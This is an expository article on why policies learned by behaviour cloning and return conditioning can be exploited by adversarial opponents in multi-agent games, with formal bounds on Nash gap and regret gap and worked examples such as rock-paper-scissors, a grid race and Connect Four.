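# How opponents exploit policies learned by imitation and return conditioning

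## Imitation, return conditioning and exploitability

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from recordings of people or other programs. It needs examples of good play but no formula for scoring it, so it is easy to use wherever recordings already exist. *NitroGen* (2026) trains a model to play video games using public gameplay videos from hundreds of games, in which overlay software shows the player's inputs. A related method, return-conditioned learning, also copies recorded actions, but it labels each action with the score that followed, so that a user can later ask for high-scoring play.

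An agent trained by imitation or return conditioning may do well against the opponents in its recordings but still lose badly to one that studies the finished agent to find a weakness. Researchers have found two main causes. The recordings rarely show how to respond to unusual play, and some of the high scores in them occurred only because the opponent played poorly.

### The game

The usual setting is a two-player zero-sum Markov game, which goes back to Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953). At each step, both players see the current state $s$ and simultaneously choose actions, $a$ for player one and $b$ for player two. The game is zero-sum because player one receives the reward $r(s,a,b)$ and player two receives $-r(s,a,b)$. The game then moves to a next state with probabilities that depend on $s$, $a$ and $b$. Games with alternating turns also fit this model if the waiting player has a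 single dummy action.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Write $\mu$ for player one's policy and $\nu$ for player two's. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, and the value of the pair is player one's expected return,

$$V^{\mu,\nu} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. (Some papers drop $\gamma$ and stop the game after a fixed number of steps.) Player one tries to make $V$ large and player two tries to make it small.

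If player two's policy $\nu$ is fixed, player one faces an ordinary optimisation problem, and a policy that earns the most against $\nu$ is a best response to $\nu$. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing only their own policy.

When the opponent is unknown, it is less obvious what "best" should mean, since a daring policy may crush weak opponents and lose to strong ones. In 1994 Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, took over the game theorists' answer, which is to judge every policy "with respect to the opponent that makes it look the worst". The winner by that standard is the maximin policy, the one that attains $\max_\mu \min_\nu V^{\mu,\nu}$. In a two-player zero-sum game the minimax theorem, which Ganzfried (2026) restates in *Projected Exploitability Descent for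 Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, says that

$$\max_\mu \min_\nu V^{\mu,\nu} = \min_\nu \max_\mu V^{\mu,\nu} = v^*.$$

The value of the game is $v^*$. Player one's policy in any Nash equilibrium is a maximin policy, which earns at least $v^*$ on average against any opponent. Nash equilibria still exist with three or more players, but they no longer provide this guarantee.

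Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest useful example. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The maximin policy throws each shape with probability 1/3, and the value of the game is 0. Any policy without randomness loses every round to an opponent who has worked it out. But the maximin policy also averages 0 against an opponent who always throws rock, while always throwing paper would earn 1 per round.

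### Copying actions

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning that predicts the demonstrator's action from the situation, and the result is a clone. Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of recorded situations and actions. A large loss means that the policy gave low probability to things the demonstrator did.

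This is maximum likelihood estimation, the standard statistical recipe of choosing the model under which the observed data are most probable. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, write it out for a two-player game. The probability of a whole recorded game is a product: the chance of the starting state, times, at each step, player one's action probability, player two's action probability and the chance of the next state. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and only one group of terms in that sum depends on $\mu$. The rules of the game drop out of the problem, and so does the other player, so each side's clone can come from its own actions alone. When the states are few enough to list, the solution is a count,

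$$\hat\mu(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)},$$

with $N(s)$ the number of times state $s$ occurs in the data and $N(s,a)$ the number of times the demonstrator chose $a$ there. If $N(s)=0$ the data put no constraint on the clone at all, and Freihaut and colleagues fill the hole with equal probabilities. An opponent who can steer the game into such a state meets that filler instead of the expert.

Real games have far too many states to count, so a neural network has to generalise between them. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that, in this case, more data bring the clone's distribution over whole episodes closer to the expert's if the model can represent the expert's policy. This is a strong result, but it concerns the episodes that the expert produces with the other players the expert had. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that includes imitation learning for robots, warns that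 a low imitation error does not guarantee success in use, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that come up. A dataset's coverage means which situations and actions it contains, and how often.

Now take a thousand throws of rock-paper-scissors from players who favour rock, with 500 rocks, 250 papers and 250 scissors. The game has a single state, so coverage is perfect, and counting gives a clone that throws rock with probability 0.5 and the other two with probability 0.25 each. It copies its source exactly. (A programmer who makes the clone play its likeliest action every time, a common shortcut, ends up with constant rock, which loses every round to paper.)

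### Asking for a high return

A clone reproduces the mistakes in its data in proportion to how often the demonstrators made them. Return conditioning is meant to keep the simplicity of cloning while reproducing the better behavior in the data. The idea began with agents that learn by acting in their environment. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) popularized it for learning from fixed recordings, using a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models.

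The first step is labelling. For every step $t$ of a recorded episode the programmer computes the return-to-go, the part of the return that was still to come:

$$\hat R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}.$$

An episode with rewards 2, 0 and 5 gets the labels 7, 5 and 5. The episode becomes a sequence of triples, $\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2$ and so on, and the transformer learns to predict each action from the current return-to-go, the current state and the recent history. Training uses the same loss as cloning, which is cross-entropy (the negative log-likelihood above) for discrete actions and squared error for continuous ones, and it does not estimate how good an action is.

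At test time there are no recorded future rewards to sum, so the user supplies the first return label. If that label is 7 and the model's first action earns a reward of 2, the program subtracts the reward and conditions the next action on a return of 5. It repeats this at each step until the episode ends.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the appeal of return conditioning with a shortest-path problem. They trained a model only on random walks through a graph, labelled with their returns, and it produced shortest paths when conditioned on the highest possible return. On nine standard datasets of simulated walking and running robots, their Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on a scale where 100 is expert level, against 46.4 for plain behaviour cloning. On most tasks, it did about as well as the best result from cloning only the top 10, 25 or 40 per cent of the data by return. Return conditioning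 can therefore be thought of, roughly, as cloning the episodes that turned out well. The robots had no opponent, so whether an episode turned out well depended largely on their own actions.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the exact version. With unlimited data, a return-conditioned policy asked for return $g$ plays

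$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s,a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)},$$

where $\beta$ is the policy that produced the data. This is Bayes' rule. The policy starts from the demonstrators' habits and scales each action up or down according to how often the requested return followed it.

In rock-paper-scissors the effect is easy to compute. When the rock-favouring players play one another, paper wins half the time it appears, and rock and scissors each win a quarter of the time. Conditioning on a win multiplies the players' habits (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) by these win rates and rescales, which gives rock 0.4, paper 0.4 and scissors 0.2. This policy earns 0.05 a round against the original players, whereas constant paper would earn 0.25, so conditioning moves the policy only part of the way towards the best response. The win rates also depend on that particular set of opponents. Xiaohang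 Tang, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer*, designed their method around the concern that a high return in the data may reflect a weak behaviour opponent, the opponent whose play the dataset records.

The transformer itself seems to matter less than the conditioning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a version without a transformer that matched the Decision Transformer on most of the robot tasks with a small fraction of the parameters. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the model needs only the latest return-to-go. Consecutive labels differ only by a reward already received, which adds no information about the future once the model has the history of observations and actions. The paper's simplified model also scored better. In every version, a user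 can set a target far above anything in the data, and training does not determine what the policy does then.

### Value gap and exploitability

There are two natural ways to grade a clone, and they can disagree completely. The formulas below follow Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*. Let $\pi$ be the full set of learned policies, one for each player, $\pi^E$ the experts' policies, and $V_i$ the expected return of player $i$. The value gap is

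$$\text{ValueGap}(\pi) = \max_i \left( V_i^{\pi^E} - V_i^{\pi} \right),$$

which is how much worse the clones do than the experts when nobody deviates. Exploitability, or the Nash gap, concerns what happens when somebody does. Player $i$'s incentive to deviate is

$$\delta_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi_i'} V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}} - V_i^{\pi},$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's policies. It is the gain from switching to a best response while the others stay put. All the $\delta_i$ are zero exactly when $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium.

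Authors then combine the players' incentives in different ways, sometimes under the same name. Bergerault and colleagues take the largest and call it the Nash gap, and Ganzfried takes the largest and calls it exploitability. Freihaut and colleagues define their Nash gap as $V^{\mu^*,\nu} - V^{\mu,\nu^*}$, with $\mu^*$ and $\nu^*$ the two best responses, and this is the sum of both players' gains. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a widely used software library for research on games, has both a sum, NashConv, and an average, exploitability. Here is what the three conventions give for the rock-paper-scissors clone, first when two copies of it meet and then when one copy meets the one-third policy:

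| Convention | Clone and clone | Clone and one-third policy |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over players | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sum over players | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Average over players | 0.25 | 0.125 |

A twofold difference in exploitability between papers may only reflect different definitions. Units also vary, and poker results are often given in thousandths of a blind (the compulsory opening bet) per hand. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a report on reproducing earlier results, needed a single definition to make its comparisons meaningful.

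The exploitability of a single policy $\mu$ is $v^* - \min_\nu V^{\mu,\nu}$, the difference between the value a maximin policy guarantees and the value $\mu$ guarantees.

The 0.25 in the table comes from an opponent who always plays paper. Paper beats the clone's rock half the time and loses to its scissors a quarter of the time, for an average gain of $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$ a round. Always playing rock breaks even against the clone and always playing scissors loses 0.25, so paper is the best response. Against the players it learned from, the clone breaks even, as they do against each other. Its value gap is therefore zero, and a test against the recorded opponents would not reveal the weakness.

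The clone inherited its weakness from the players it copied. Jingwu Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, separate inherited weakness from new weakness by subtracting the expert's exploitability from the learner's, and call the difference the regret gap. This clone's regret gap is zero. If the expert plays an equilibrium, its exploitability is zero, so any exploitability in the clone arose during the copying.

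### Recorded opponents and determined ones

Good results against recorded opponents may not show how a policy would do against a determined one. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) makes a similar distinction for very large populations, where each agent responds to the behaviour of the crowd. It distinguishes how well a learned policy does while everyone else still plays like the expert from whether anyone would gain by deviating once the whole population has adopted it.

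Littman trained four agents to play a simple soccer game on a four-by-five grid. Two used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action, and two used a variant that plans for the worst-case opponent. All four won more than 99 per cent of their games against an opponent that moved at random. Littman then froze each agent and trained a challenger specifically to beat it. Against these challengers, the worst-case agents still won 35 and 37.5 per cent of their games, but the ordinary Q-learners won none.

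Newer training methods have made agents harder to exploit, but not impossible to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze agents trained by several methods, including some that train against a growing pool of opponents, and trained a new learner to exploit each one. Agents trained with an opponent in the game were mostly harder to exploit than one pretrained alone, but the exploiter eventually won more than half its games against every one of them.

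None of these agents learned by imitation. Littman attributed his Q-learners' collapse largely to their lack of randomness, since every deterministic attack in his game has a perfect defence. A policy that imitates demonstrators can randomise as they did, and if they played a Nash equilibrium, a faithful copy should have the same guarantee against exploitation.

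## Why an exact copy of an expert can still be exploited

A clone is guaranteed to match the expert only in situations that the recordings cover. An equilibrium often depends on moves that nobody plays. The opponent keeps to the usual path because the expert would punish it for leaving, so the recordings never show the punishment. A clone trained on them learns the usual path but has to guess how to respond when an opponent leaves it.

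### A ten-step example

In a hypothetical 10-step game, the opponent chooses at step 1 between the main line, where both sides earn 0 at every step, and a side line. On the side line, the expert replies with either a refutation or a blunder at each of the nine remaining steps. The expert gains 1 and the opponent loses 1 after each refutation, while the opponent gains 3 and the expert loses 3 after each blunder.

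The expert always plays the refutation, so the opponent would lose 9 in total by leaving the main line and therefore stays on it. Their strategies form a Nash equilibrium with value 0, and every recorded game follows the main line.

A clone trained by counting the expert's moves matches the expert perfectly on the main line, with the lowest possible training loss and a value gap of zero. It has no data on the side line, so it plays each reply there with probability 1/2. An opponent who leaves the main line at step 1 earns $\tfrac12 \cdot 3 - \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 1$ per step on average, or 9 over the rest of the game, so the clone's exploitability is 9, compared with 0 for the expert.

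The result depends on the guessed probability $p$ that the clone finds the refutation. The opponent earns $3(1-p) - p = 3 - 4p$ per step, so it gains nothing by leaving the main line once $p$ reaches 3/4. A neural network that generalises well from the main line might reach that threshold, while one with the same training loss that generalises badly might blunder every time and lose 27.

More recordings of the same players would not help. A second game could be the same except that the two replies have swapped effects, so that the refutation is now the blunder. Recordings of the two games would be identical because they never include the side line. A learner that plays one of the replies with probability $p$ loses $3-4p$ per step in one game and $4p-1$ in the other. These losses add up to 2 per step, or 18 over nine steps, so the learner loses at least 9 in at least one of the games. This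 holds for every learning algorithm and any number of recordings, as long as the learner gets no information about rewards on the side line.

### Compounding error with a single agent

Imitation learning suffers from compounding error even without opponents. A cloned driver steers slightly wrong and drifts toward the edge of the lane, where it has fewer recordings to learn from, so it is more likely to err again. If the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's states, and each error can ruin all the remaining steps, the loss over $H$ steps can be on the order of $\epsilon H^2$. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, that is 10 out of a maximum total reward of 100. Jingwu Tang and colleagues prove a value-gap bound of the same form for games in which a learner clones all the players together and nobody deviates.

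This loss disappears when $\epsilon$ does. A lone clone that makes no errors on the expert's states never leaves them, because only its own mistakes could take it anywhere else. For a single agent, as Jingwu Tang and colleagues also show, the regret gap and the value gap are the same number. With no other players, the most anyone could gain by deviating is the distance to the best possible return $V^*$, and $V^*$ cancels when the expert's distance is subtracted from the learner's:

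$$(V^* - V^{\pi}) - (V^* - V^{\pi^E}) = V^{\pi^E} - V^{\pi}.$$

An opponent adds another way off the recorded path, one that works even when the clone has made no mistakes at all.

### Splitting the gain from a deviation

Jingwu Tang and colleagues study a mediator that recommends an action to each agent, as a navigation app recommends routes to drivers. The expert might be an earlier version of the app. Obedient drivers follow whatever the app recommends, but strategic drivers take another route if it suits them better. Write $V_i(\pi)$ for player $i$'s expected return when everyone follows policy $\pi$, and $V_i(\pi,\phi)$ for the return when player $i$ deviates by some rule $\phi$ while the others follow $\pi$. The gain from deviating against a learned policy then splits into three parts:

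$$V_i(\pi,\phi) - V_i(\pi) = \underbrace{V_i(\pi,\phi) - V_i(\pi^E,\phi)}_{\text{off-path error}} + \underbrace{V_i(\pi^E,\phi) - V_i(\pi^E)}_{\text{expert's weakness}} + \underbrace{V_i(\pi^E) - V_i(\pi)}_{\text{value difference}}.$$

The decomposition is simple algebra, but it separates what imitation can control from what it cannot. Training reduces the value difference. The expert's weakness does not depend on the clone, and it is never positive if the expert plays an equilibrium. The off-path error compares the clone and the expert in the states that the deviation leads to, which may be absent from the demonstrations. In the ten-step game, the opponent's gain of 9 is the sum of the off-path error of $9 - (-9) = 18$, the expert's weakness of $-9$ and the value difference of 0.

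Their Theorem 4.3 shows how bad the off-path error can be. In its example game, two agents share one reward and have three actions each. The expert recommends action 1 to both agents at the start, which leads to a path with no reward. If agent one plays action 2 instead, the pair lands in a state that the expert never visits. The expert would recommend action 3 to both agents there, but the learned policy recommends action 1. Under that recommendation, agent one can play action 2 again and reach a chain of states that each give a reward of 1. Expert and learner visit the same states and take the same actions with the same frequencies, so their value gap is zero for every reward function. The regret gap is nevertheless $H - 2$, or 98 in a game of 100 steps.

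Because the agents share the reward, this deviation benefits both. The theorem is therefore about an equilibrium breaking down, not a player losing to a rival. A separate paper covers the competitive version.

A small regret gap is a more demanding goal than a small value gap. Jingwu Tang and colleagues prove that a learner who matches the expert's regret for every reward function, with every deviation allowed, also matches the expert's value. Matching regret for only one reward function does not guarantee this, because a game can have two equilibria with zero regret but different payoffs.

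### Rarely visited states

Perhaps the expert does visit every state, but some of them only rarely. Suppose that every state accounts for at least a fraction $\beta$ of the expert's visits, and that no single step can cost the expert more than $u$ over the rest of the game. If the clone's average error over the expert's visits is $\epsilon$, then Jingwu Tang and colleagues bound the regret gap by a constant times

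$$\frac{\epsilon\, u\, H}{\beta},$$

and they construct a game in which it really is that large.

The factor $1/\beta$ arises because $\epsilon$ is an average over the states the expert visits. If a state makes up 0.1 per cent of those visits ($\beta = 0.001$), a clone can be wrong every time it reaches that state and still have $\epsilon = 0.001$. An opponent who can regularly force play into that state then faces a clone whose error rate there is $\epsilon/\beta = 0.001/0.001 = 1$.

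In most games $\beta$ is tiny. The visit frequencies add up to 1, so $\beta$ cannot exceed one divided by the number of states, and a game with a million states has a $1/\beta$ of at least a million. $1/\beta$ can also grow exponentially with the length of the game. If a position arises only after six choices in a row that the expert makes one time in ten, it occurs in one game in a million. When $1/\beta$ is this large, the bound usually exceeds the largest loss the game allows and so provides no information.

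Practice in the environment does not remove the factor either. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations and then trains against it, which lets it see where its own policy leads. For the value gap this improves the dependence on length from $H^2$ to $H$. For the regret gap it leaves the same $1/\beta$ as cloning. Practice can show a learner where a deviation leads, but it can't show what the expert would have done there. (Two algorithms from the same paper, MALICE and BLADES, do avoid the factor, MALICE by reweighting demonstrations that cover every state and BLADES by questioning the expert.)

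### How many recordings a clone needs

These bounds take the error $\epsilon$ as given. In their May 2025 paper, Freihaut and colleagues work out how many recorded games $N$ it takes to make a clone of a two-player zero-sum equilibrium hard to exploit. They also replace $\beta$ with a quantity that ignores states no attacker would want to reach. Let $d^{\mu,\nu}(s)$ be the share of play, discounted by $\gamma$, that state $s$ takes up when the players use $\mu$ and $\nu$. Then with probability at least $1-p$ the clones $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\nu$ satisfy

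$$\text{NashGap}(\hat\mu,\hat\nu) \le C \cdot \frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{|S|\,A\,\log^2(2|S|/p)}{N}},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $A$ is the number of actions of the player who has more. The new quantity is the concentrability coefficient,

$$C = \max_{\mu \in \text{BR}(\hat\nu)} \max_s \frac{d^{\mu,\nu^E}(s)}{d^{\mu^E,\nu^E}(s)} + \max_{\nu \in \text{BR}(\hat\mu)} \max_s \frac{d^{\mu^E,\nu}(s)}{d^{\mu^E,\nu^E}(s)},$$

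with BR standing for the set of best responses. Each ratio compares how often a state comes up under attack with how often it comes up in the recordings. If a state makes up 1 per cent of recorded play and an attack brings it up half the time, its ratio is 50.

The attacker in these formulas faces the expert rather than the clone because of how the proof bounds the Nash gap. The proof splits the gap into one error for each clone. For player two's clone, the error is $V^{\mu^*,\hat\nu} - V^{\mu^*,\nu^E}$, the extra return that the attacker $\mu^*$ gets by playing against the clone instead of the expert. This error is at most a constant times the disagreement between clone and expert, summed over the states that $\mu^*$ and the expert would visit when playing each other. The data contains no games between those two, so the proof reweights the recorded states to imitate such a game, and the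 largest weight is one of the ratios in $C$. The other factor in the bound is the clone's average disagreement with the expert on recorded states, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$.

By this bound, halving the gap takes four times as many games, and a coefficient ten times larger takes a hundred times as many for the same gap. If an attack can reach a state that never occurs in the recordings, the ratio's denominator is zero and the bound becomes infinite.

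### When no amount of data is enough

Freihaut and colleagues use a family of zero-sum games to rule out the possibility that the infinite bound only reflects a weak proof. The experts' opening actions lead to a path worth 0. If either player deviates, play moves to a state that is not in the recordings. Each player has one safe action in that state, and any other action can let the opponent steer play into a region where the opponent receives a reward of 1 per step from then on. The games differ only in which action is safe and all produce the same recordings, so the learner has to guess. For every algorithm that learns from fixed recordings, some game in the family leaves an expected Nash gap of at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

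This result holds even if the imitator has infinitely many recordings and knows exactly how actions move the game from state to state. Each pair of actions in the critical state leads to a different new state, so the imitator could learn which action is safe only from the rewards, which it does not see. In the game behind Theorem 4.3, by contrast, a learner that knew the transitions could have steered back towards states the expert had visited.

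The paper also tested cloning on this game with recordings that contained its two equilibrium paths in different proportions. Cloning worked when the recordings covered both paths and failed when they covered only one.

Freihaut and colleagues point out that this reverses what researchers know about single agents. With one agent, knowing the dynamics can reduce the number of demonstrations a learner needs, but querying the expert is no better than cloning in the worst case. When there are strategic opponents, querying the expert does help, while knowing the dynamics brings no significant improvement. Their algorithms MAIL-BRO and MURMAIL therefore rely on expert queries.

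In that family of games, a player who leaves the quiet path does just as well, even against the expert, so leaving is also a best response. The May paper therefore gave some reason for hope about other games. If each expert policy is the only best response to the other, the coefficient computed for the experts themselves is as small as possible, and cloning should work well.

In October 2025, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues showed in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* that a finite coefficient for the experts is not enough. A clone does not converge to the expert in states for which it has no data, so the best response to the clone can differ from the best response to the expert no matter how many games the learner has seen.

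Their counterexample has only three states. At the start, player two chooses between a quiet state worth 0 and a room where the players play a version of matching pennies. Both show heads or tails, and player one wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't, with a bonus $\Delta$ on top when both show heads. With correct play the room is worth $\Delta/(4+\Delta)$ to player one, which is slightly more than 0. Player two therefore never enters it against the expert, and the recordings never show it. The paper calls entering the room an irrational deviation, since an equilibrium player would make the intruder pay, but it can be profitable against someone who has not learned how to play there. The ten-step game works the same way, with a deviation that loses 9 to the expert and wins 9 from the clone. (It is also the harsher example, because guessing evenly is close to correct in matching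 pennies.)

The October paper proves that for every algorithm that learns from fixed recordings, there is a game with a finite coefficient for the experts in which the expected Nash gap is at least $(H-1)/60$, where $H$ is the number of steps in the game. This lower bound grows linearly with $H$ and reaches 10 at 601 steps.

The deciding coefficient is $C_{\max}$, the largest value over all the policies the learner might end up with. To bring the gap down to $\epsilon$, any algorithm that imitates from fixed recordings needs at least on the order of $C_{\max}/\epsilon^2$ samples in the worst case, while cloning needs at most on the order of $C_{\max}^2/\epsilon^2$, leaving aside factors for the size of the game. Cloning is therefore close to the best possible use of such data. If a clone of equilibrium play fails for lack of coverage, a better imitation algorithm cannot, in general, fix the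 problem using the same recordings. Learning from recordings that include rewards is a separate problem with different coverage conditions.

Freihaut and colleagues also tested cloning in an ordinary game that wasn't designed to defeat it. Two players race on a three-by-three grid, which allows 72 joint positions. The first to reach the goal in the corner earns 1 and the other loses 1. The team computed an equilibrium, recorded play from it and trained a clone on the recordings. The clone's Nash gap stayed at a constant level however much data it received. Recording a mixture of several equilibria, which visits more positions, lowered that level but did not bring it to zero.

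### What a training error can guarantee

Someone who has trained a clone usually knows its training error and wants to infer from it how exploitable the clone is. Bergerault and colleagues ask when this is possible in $n$-player games.

A learner recovers the whole equilibrium, with a Nash gap of zero, if the expert visits every state and the learner matches $\rho(s,a)$, the frequency with which state $s$ and action $a$ occur together. This is because the policy equals $\rho(s,a)/d(s)$ wherever $d(s) > 0$, where $d(s)$ is the frequency of state $s$. If the expert misses some states, the paper adapts Theorem 4.3 to show that the gap can grow in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$ even when $\rho$ matches exactly.

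A method that learns by matching only the states an expert visits, ignoring the actions, can fail even when the expert visits every state. In one of the paper's games, two players with a shared reward move among three states. The expert pair always plays one combination of actions and the learned pair always plays another, yet both pairs spend a third of their time in each state. The experts earn 2/3 per step and the learners earn −1.

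Real training leaves some error, so Bergerault and colleagues next ask how small the Nash gap can be among all policies whose frequencies differ from those of some equilibrium by exactly a given amount. They prove that computing this best case is PPAD-hard, even for a one-shot game between two players with known payoffs. PPAD is a class of problems whose hardest members, such as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, have no known efficient algorithm. The proof shows that a fast way to compute the best-case gap would reveal which actions an equilibrium uses, and from these one can recover the equilibrium. The hardness comes from games that are not zero-sum, since linear programming solves one-shot zero-sum games efficiently. In general, though, no quick formula turns a training error into a tight lower limit on exploitability.

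Upper limits are more promising in one special case. A dominant strategy is one that is best whatever the others do, such as bidding what an item is worth to you in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Let $\epsilon$ be the clone's average distance from the expert on the expert's states, where distance means the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities, for whichever player's clone is worst. If every expert plays a dominant strategy, then

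$$\text{NashGap}(\pi) \le \frac{2n\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With two players, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 0.4, while the largest possible gap is 20. This is only twice the paper's general bound on the value gap, so dominance makes exploitability almost as easy to control as ordinary imitation performance. This is because the expert's own policy is the best response to the clones, so an attacker has no reason to leave familiar states.

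Few competitive games are like this. In rock-paper-scissors, the best throw depends entirely on the other player's throw. In the ten-step game, the expert's refutation is dominant, but the opponent's decision to stay is not dominant, because leaving is better against a player who blunders.

Bergerault and colleagues cover the ground between these cases with an idea they call best-response continuity. Suppose the other players' policies move away from the experts' by at most $\epsilon$ on average over the experts' states. The question is how far a player's best response can then move, measured on the same states. If the answer is at most $\kappa(\epsilon)$ (the paper writes $\delta$), the bound becomes

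$$\text{NashGap}(\pi) \le \frac{2n\epsilon + \kappa(\epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

When a player has a dominant strategy, its best response does not change, so $\kappa = 0$. The largest possible value of $\kappa$ is 2, the distance between two policies that never choose the same action. In the ten-step game, the clone has $\epsilon = 0$, but the opponent's best response at step 1 still changes from staying to leaving.

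$\kappa$ can be as bad as possible even in games where a perfect copy would be safe. The paper describes a long chain of states with a prize at the end. Discounting makes the last state count for so little that a clone can be completely wrong there without exceeding its permitted error, and this mistake changes the other player's best response in every state. By the paper's formula, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a permitted error of 0.01, a chain of 73 states is long enough for this to happen.

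The paper suggests smoothing the game as a partial remedy, for example by giving players a small bonus for acting randomly. Best responses then tend to change gradually instead of abruptly, and random play also visits more states. But the bonus changes the game, so an equilibrium of the smoothed game may not be an equilibrium of the original.

### Games that are not the worst case

The impossibility results all have the form "for every algorithm there is a game", so they do not establish how common such games are, or whether poker or a particular video game is one of them. Checking a particular game is also difficult. Freihaut and colleagues report that $C_{\max}$ is hard to calculate even for simple environments such as the grid race.

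The theorems also assume recordings of exact equilibrium play. In practice, human players try odd openings and make mistakes, so their recordings cover more situations, including many that an equilibrium would avoid. But the humans who face those odd openings do not always respond well, and the clone copies their responses.

Perhaps the most important assumption in the constructions is that the learner can infer nothing from the recordings about a state that doesn't appear in them. In real games, many positions resemble one another, and a neural network can apply what it learned in one to others like it. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) add this kind of generalization to the theory in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*. They study linear Markov games, where a list of $k$ numbers, or features, describes each state and action. Averaged over the expert opponent's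 actions, the rewards and the probabilities of reaching each next state are linear functions of those features.

The old coefficient asked whether an attack reaches states that are rare in the recordings. The new one asks whether it produces unfamiliar features:

$$C_\varphi = \max \sqrt{\bar\varphi^\top \Lambda^{-1} \bar\varphi}.$$

Here $\bar\varphi$ is the average feature vector when a best response to some policy plays against the expert, $\Lambda$ is the average of $\varphi\varphi^\top$ over the recordings (plus a small correction that makes it invertible), and the maximum is over policies, best responses and steps of the game. A state missing from the recordings does no harm if its features are combinations of features that occur there often. $C_\varphi$ is never larger than $C_{\max}$ and can be finite when $C_{\max}$ is infinite. The number of recorded games that cloning needs then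 grows with $C_\varphi^2\, k/\epsilon^2$ and no longer depends on the number of states.

This helps only if the features are good. Giving every state the same features would make $C_\varphi$ equal to 1, its ideal value, but such features could describe a game only if the next state never depended on the current state or the players' actions. Good features are alike for two positions exactly when the positions call for the same reply. The theory provides no method for finding them.

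Viano and colleagues tested the grid race again with three sets of features. With one feature for each combination of position and action, 288 in all, the clone fitted its training data perfectly but remained exploitable. The same happened with 80 features based on similarities between positions. With 262 features from a simple neural network, the Nash gap fell to zero. The number of features evidently did not determine the result, since the set that worked was larger than one that failed and smaller than the other.

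On harder games, neural networks did not generalise well enough. A network cloned from perfect play in Tic-Tac-Toe stayed exploitable. In Connect Four the player who moves first can force a win, and Viano and colleagues cloned a solver that can do this. Moving first, the clone won no games against an approximate best response or against a solver with a little noise added to its play. It won only 54 per cent against the noisiest solver in the test. Some of these losses may be ordinary copying errors, because Connect Four has trillions of positions and no network copies the solver exactly. But missing data seem to account for a good part of them, because a network trained on the solver's replies to a wide range of deviations won 21 per cent of its games against an approximate best response and 97 per cent against the noisiest solver.

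## How asking for a high return assumes a weak opponent

If the recordings include every action many times with every possible reply, a clone reproduces the recorded players' behavior and is exactly as exploitable as they are, but a return-conditioned policy can be more exploitable. Some high returns in the data came from good play and others from an opponent's mistakes, and the return label doesn't distinguish between them. A user who asks for a high return therefore gets the actions that preceded both.

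### Where the opponent enters the formula

By Bayes' rule, a return-conditioned policy asked for return $z$ plays each action with a probability proportional to $\beta(a \mid s)\,P_\mathcal{D}(z \mid s, a)$, where $\beta$ is the recorded player's policy and $P_\mathcal{D}$ stands for probabilities over the recorded episodes. (For returns that vary continuously, *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula with probability densities.)

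In a game, the chance that $z$ follows an action is a sum over the opponent's replies $b$:

$$P_\mathcal{D}(z \mid s, a) = \sum_b \nu_\mathcal{D}(b \mid s, a)\, P_\mathcal{D}(z \mid s, a, b),$$

where $\nu_\mathcal{D}$ is the policy of the behaviour opponent. (If both players move at once, $\nu_\mathcal{D}$ does not depend on $a$.) An action gets a large weight if the behaviour opponent tended to answer it in ways that led to $z$. The replies that a better opponent would choose have no special place in the formula. The last factor covers the rest of the episode, so it also contains every later mistake by either side.

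### A game with two actions

In a game modelled on one by Xiaohang Tang and colleagues, the player chooses action A or B, the opponent sees the choice and picks one of three replies, and the game ends. Depending on the reply, action A returns 0, 6 or 6, and action B returns 1, 1 or 6. Both sides chose at random in the recorded games, so all six combinations are equally common.

The highest return in the data is 6, so a user might ask for that. It followed A two times in three and B one time in three. The recorded player chose A and B equally often, so the conditioned policy plays A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. An opponent who wants to keep the return low answers A with the reply worth 0 and B with a reply worth 1, which leaves the policy with

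$$\tfrac23 \cdot 0 + \tfrac13 \cdot 1 = \tfrac13.$$

A plain clone plays each action half the time and gets 1/2 against the same opponent. Always playing B gets 1, which makes it the maximin policy. In the worst case, asking for a high return therefore does worse than copying random moves.

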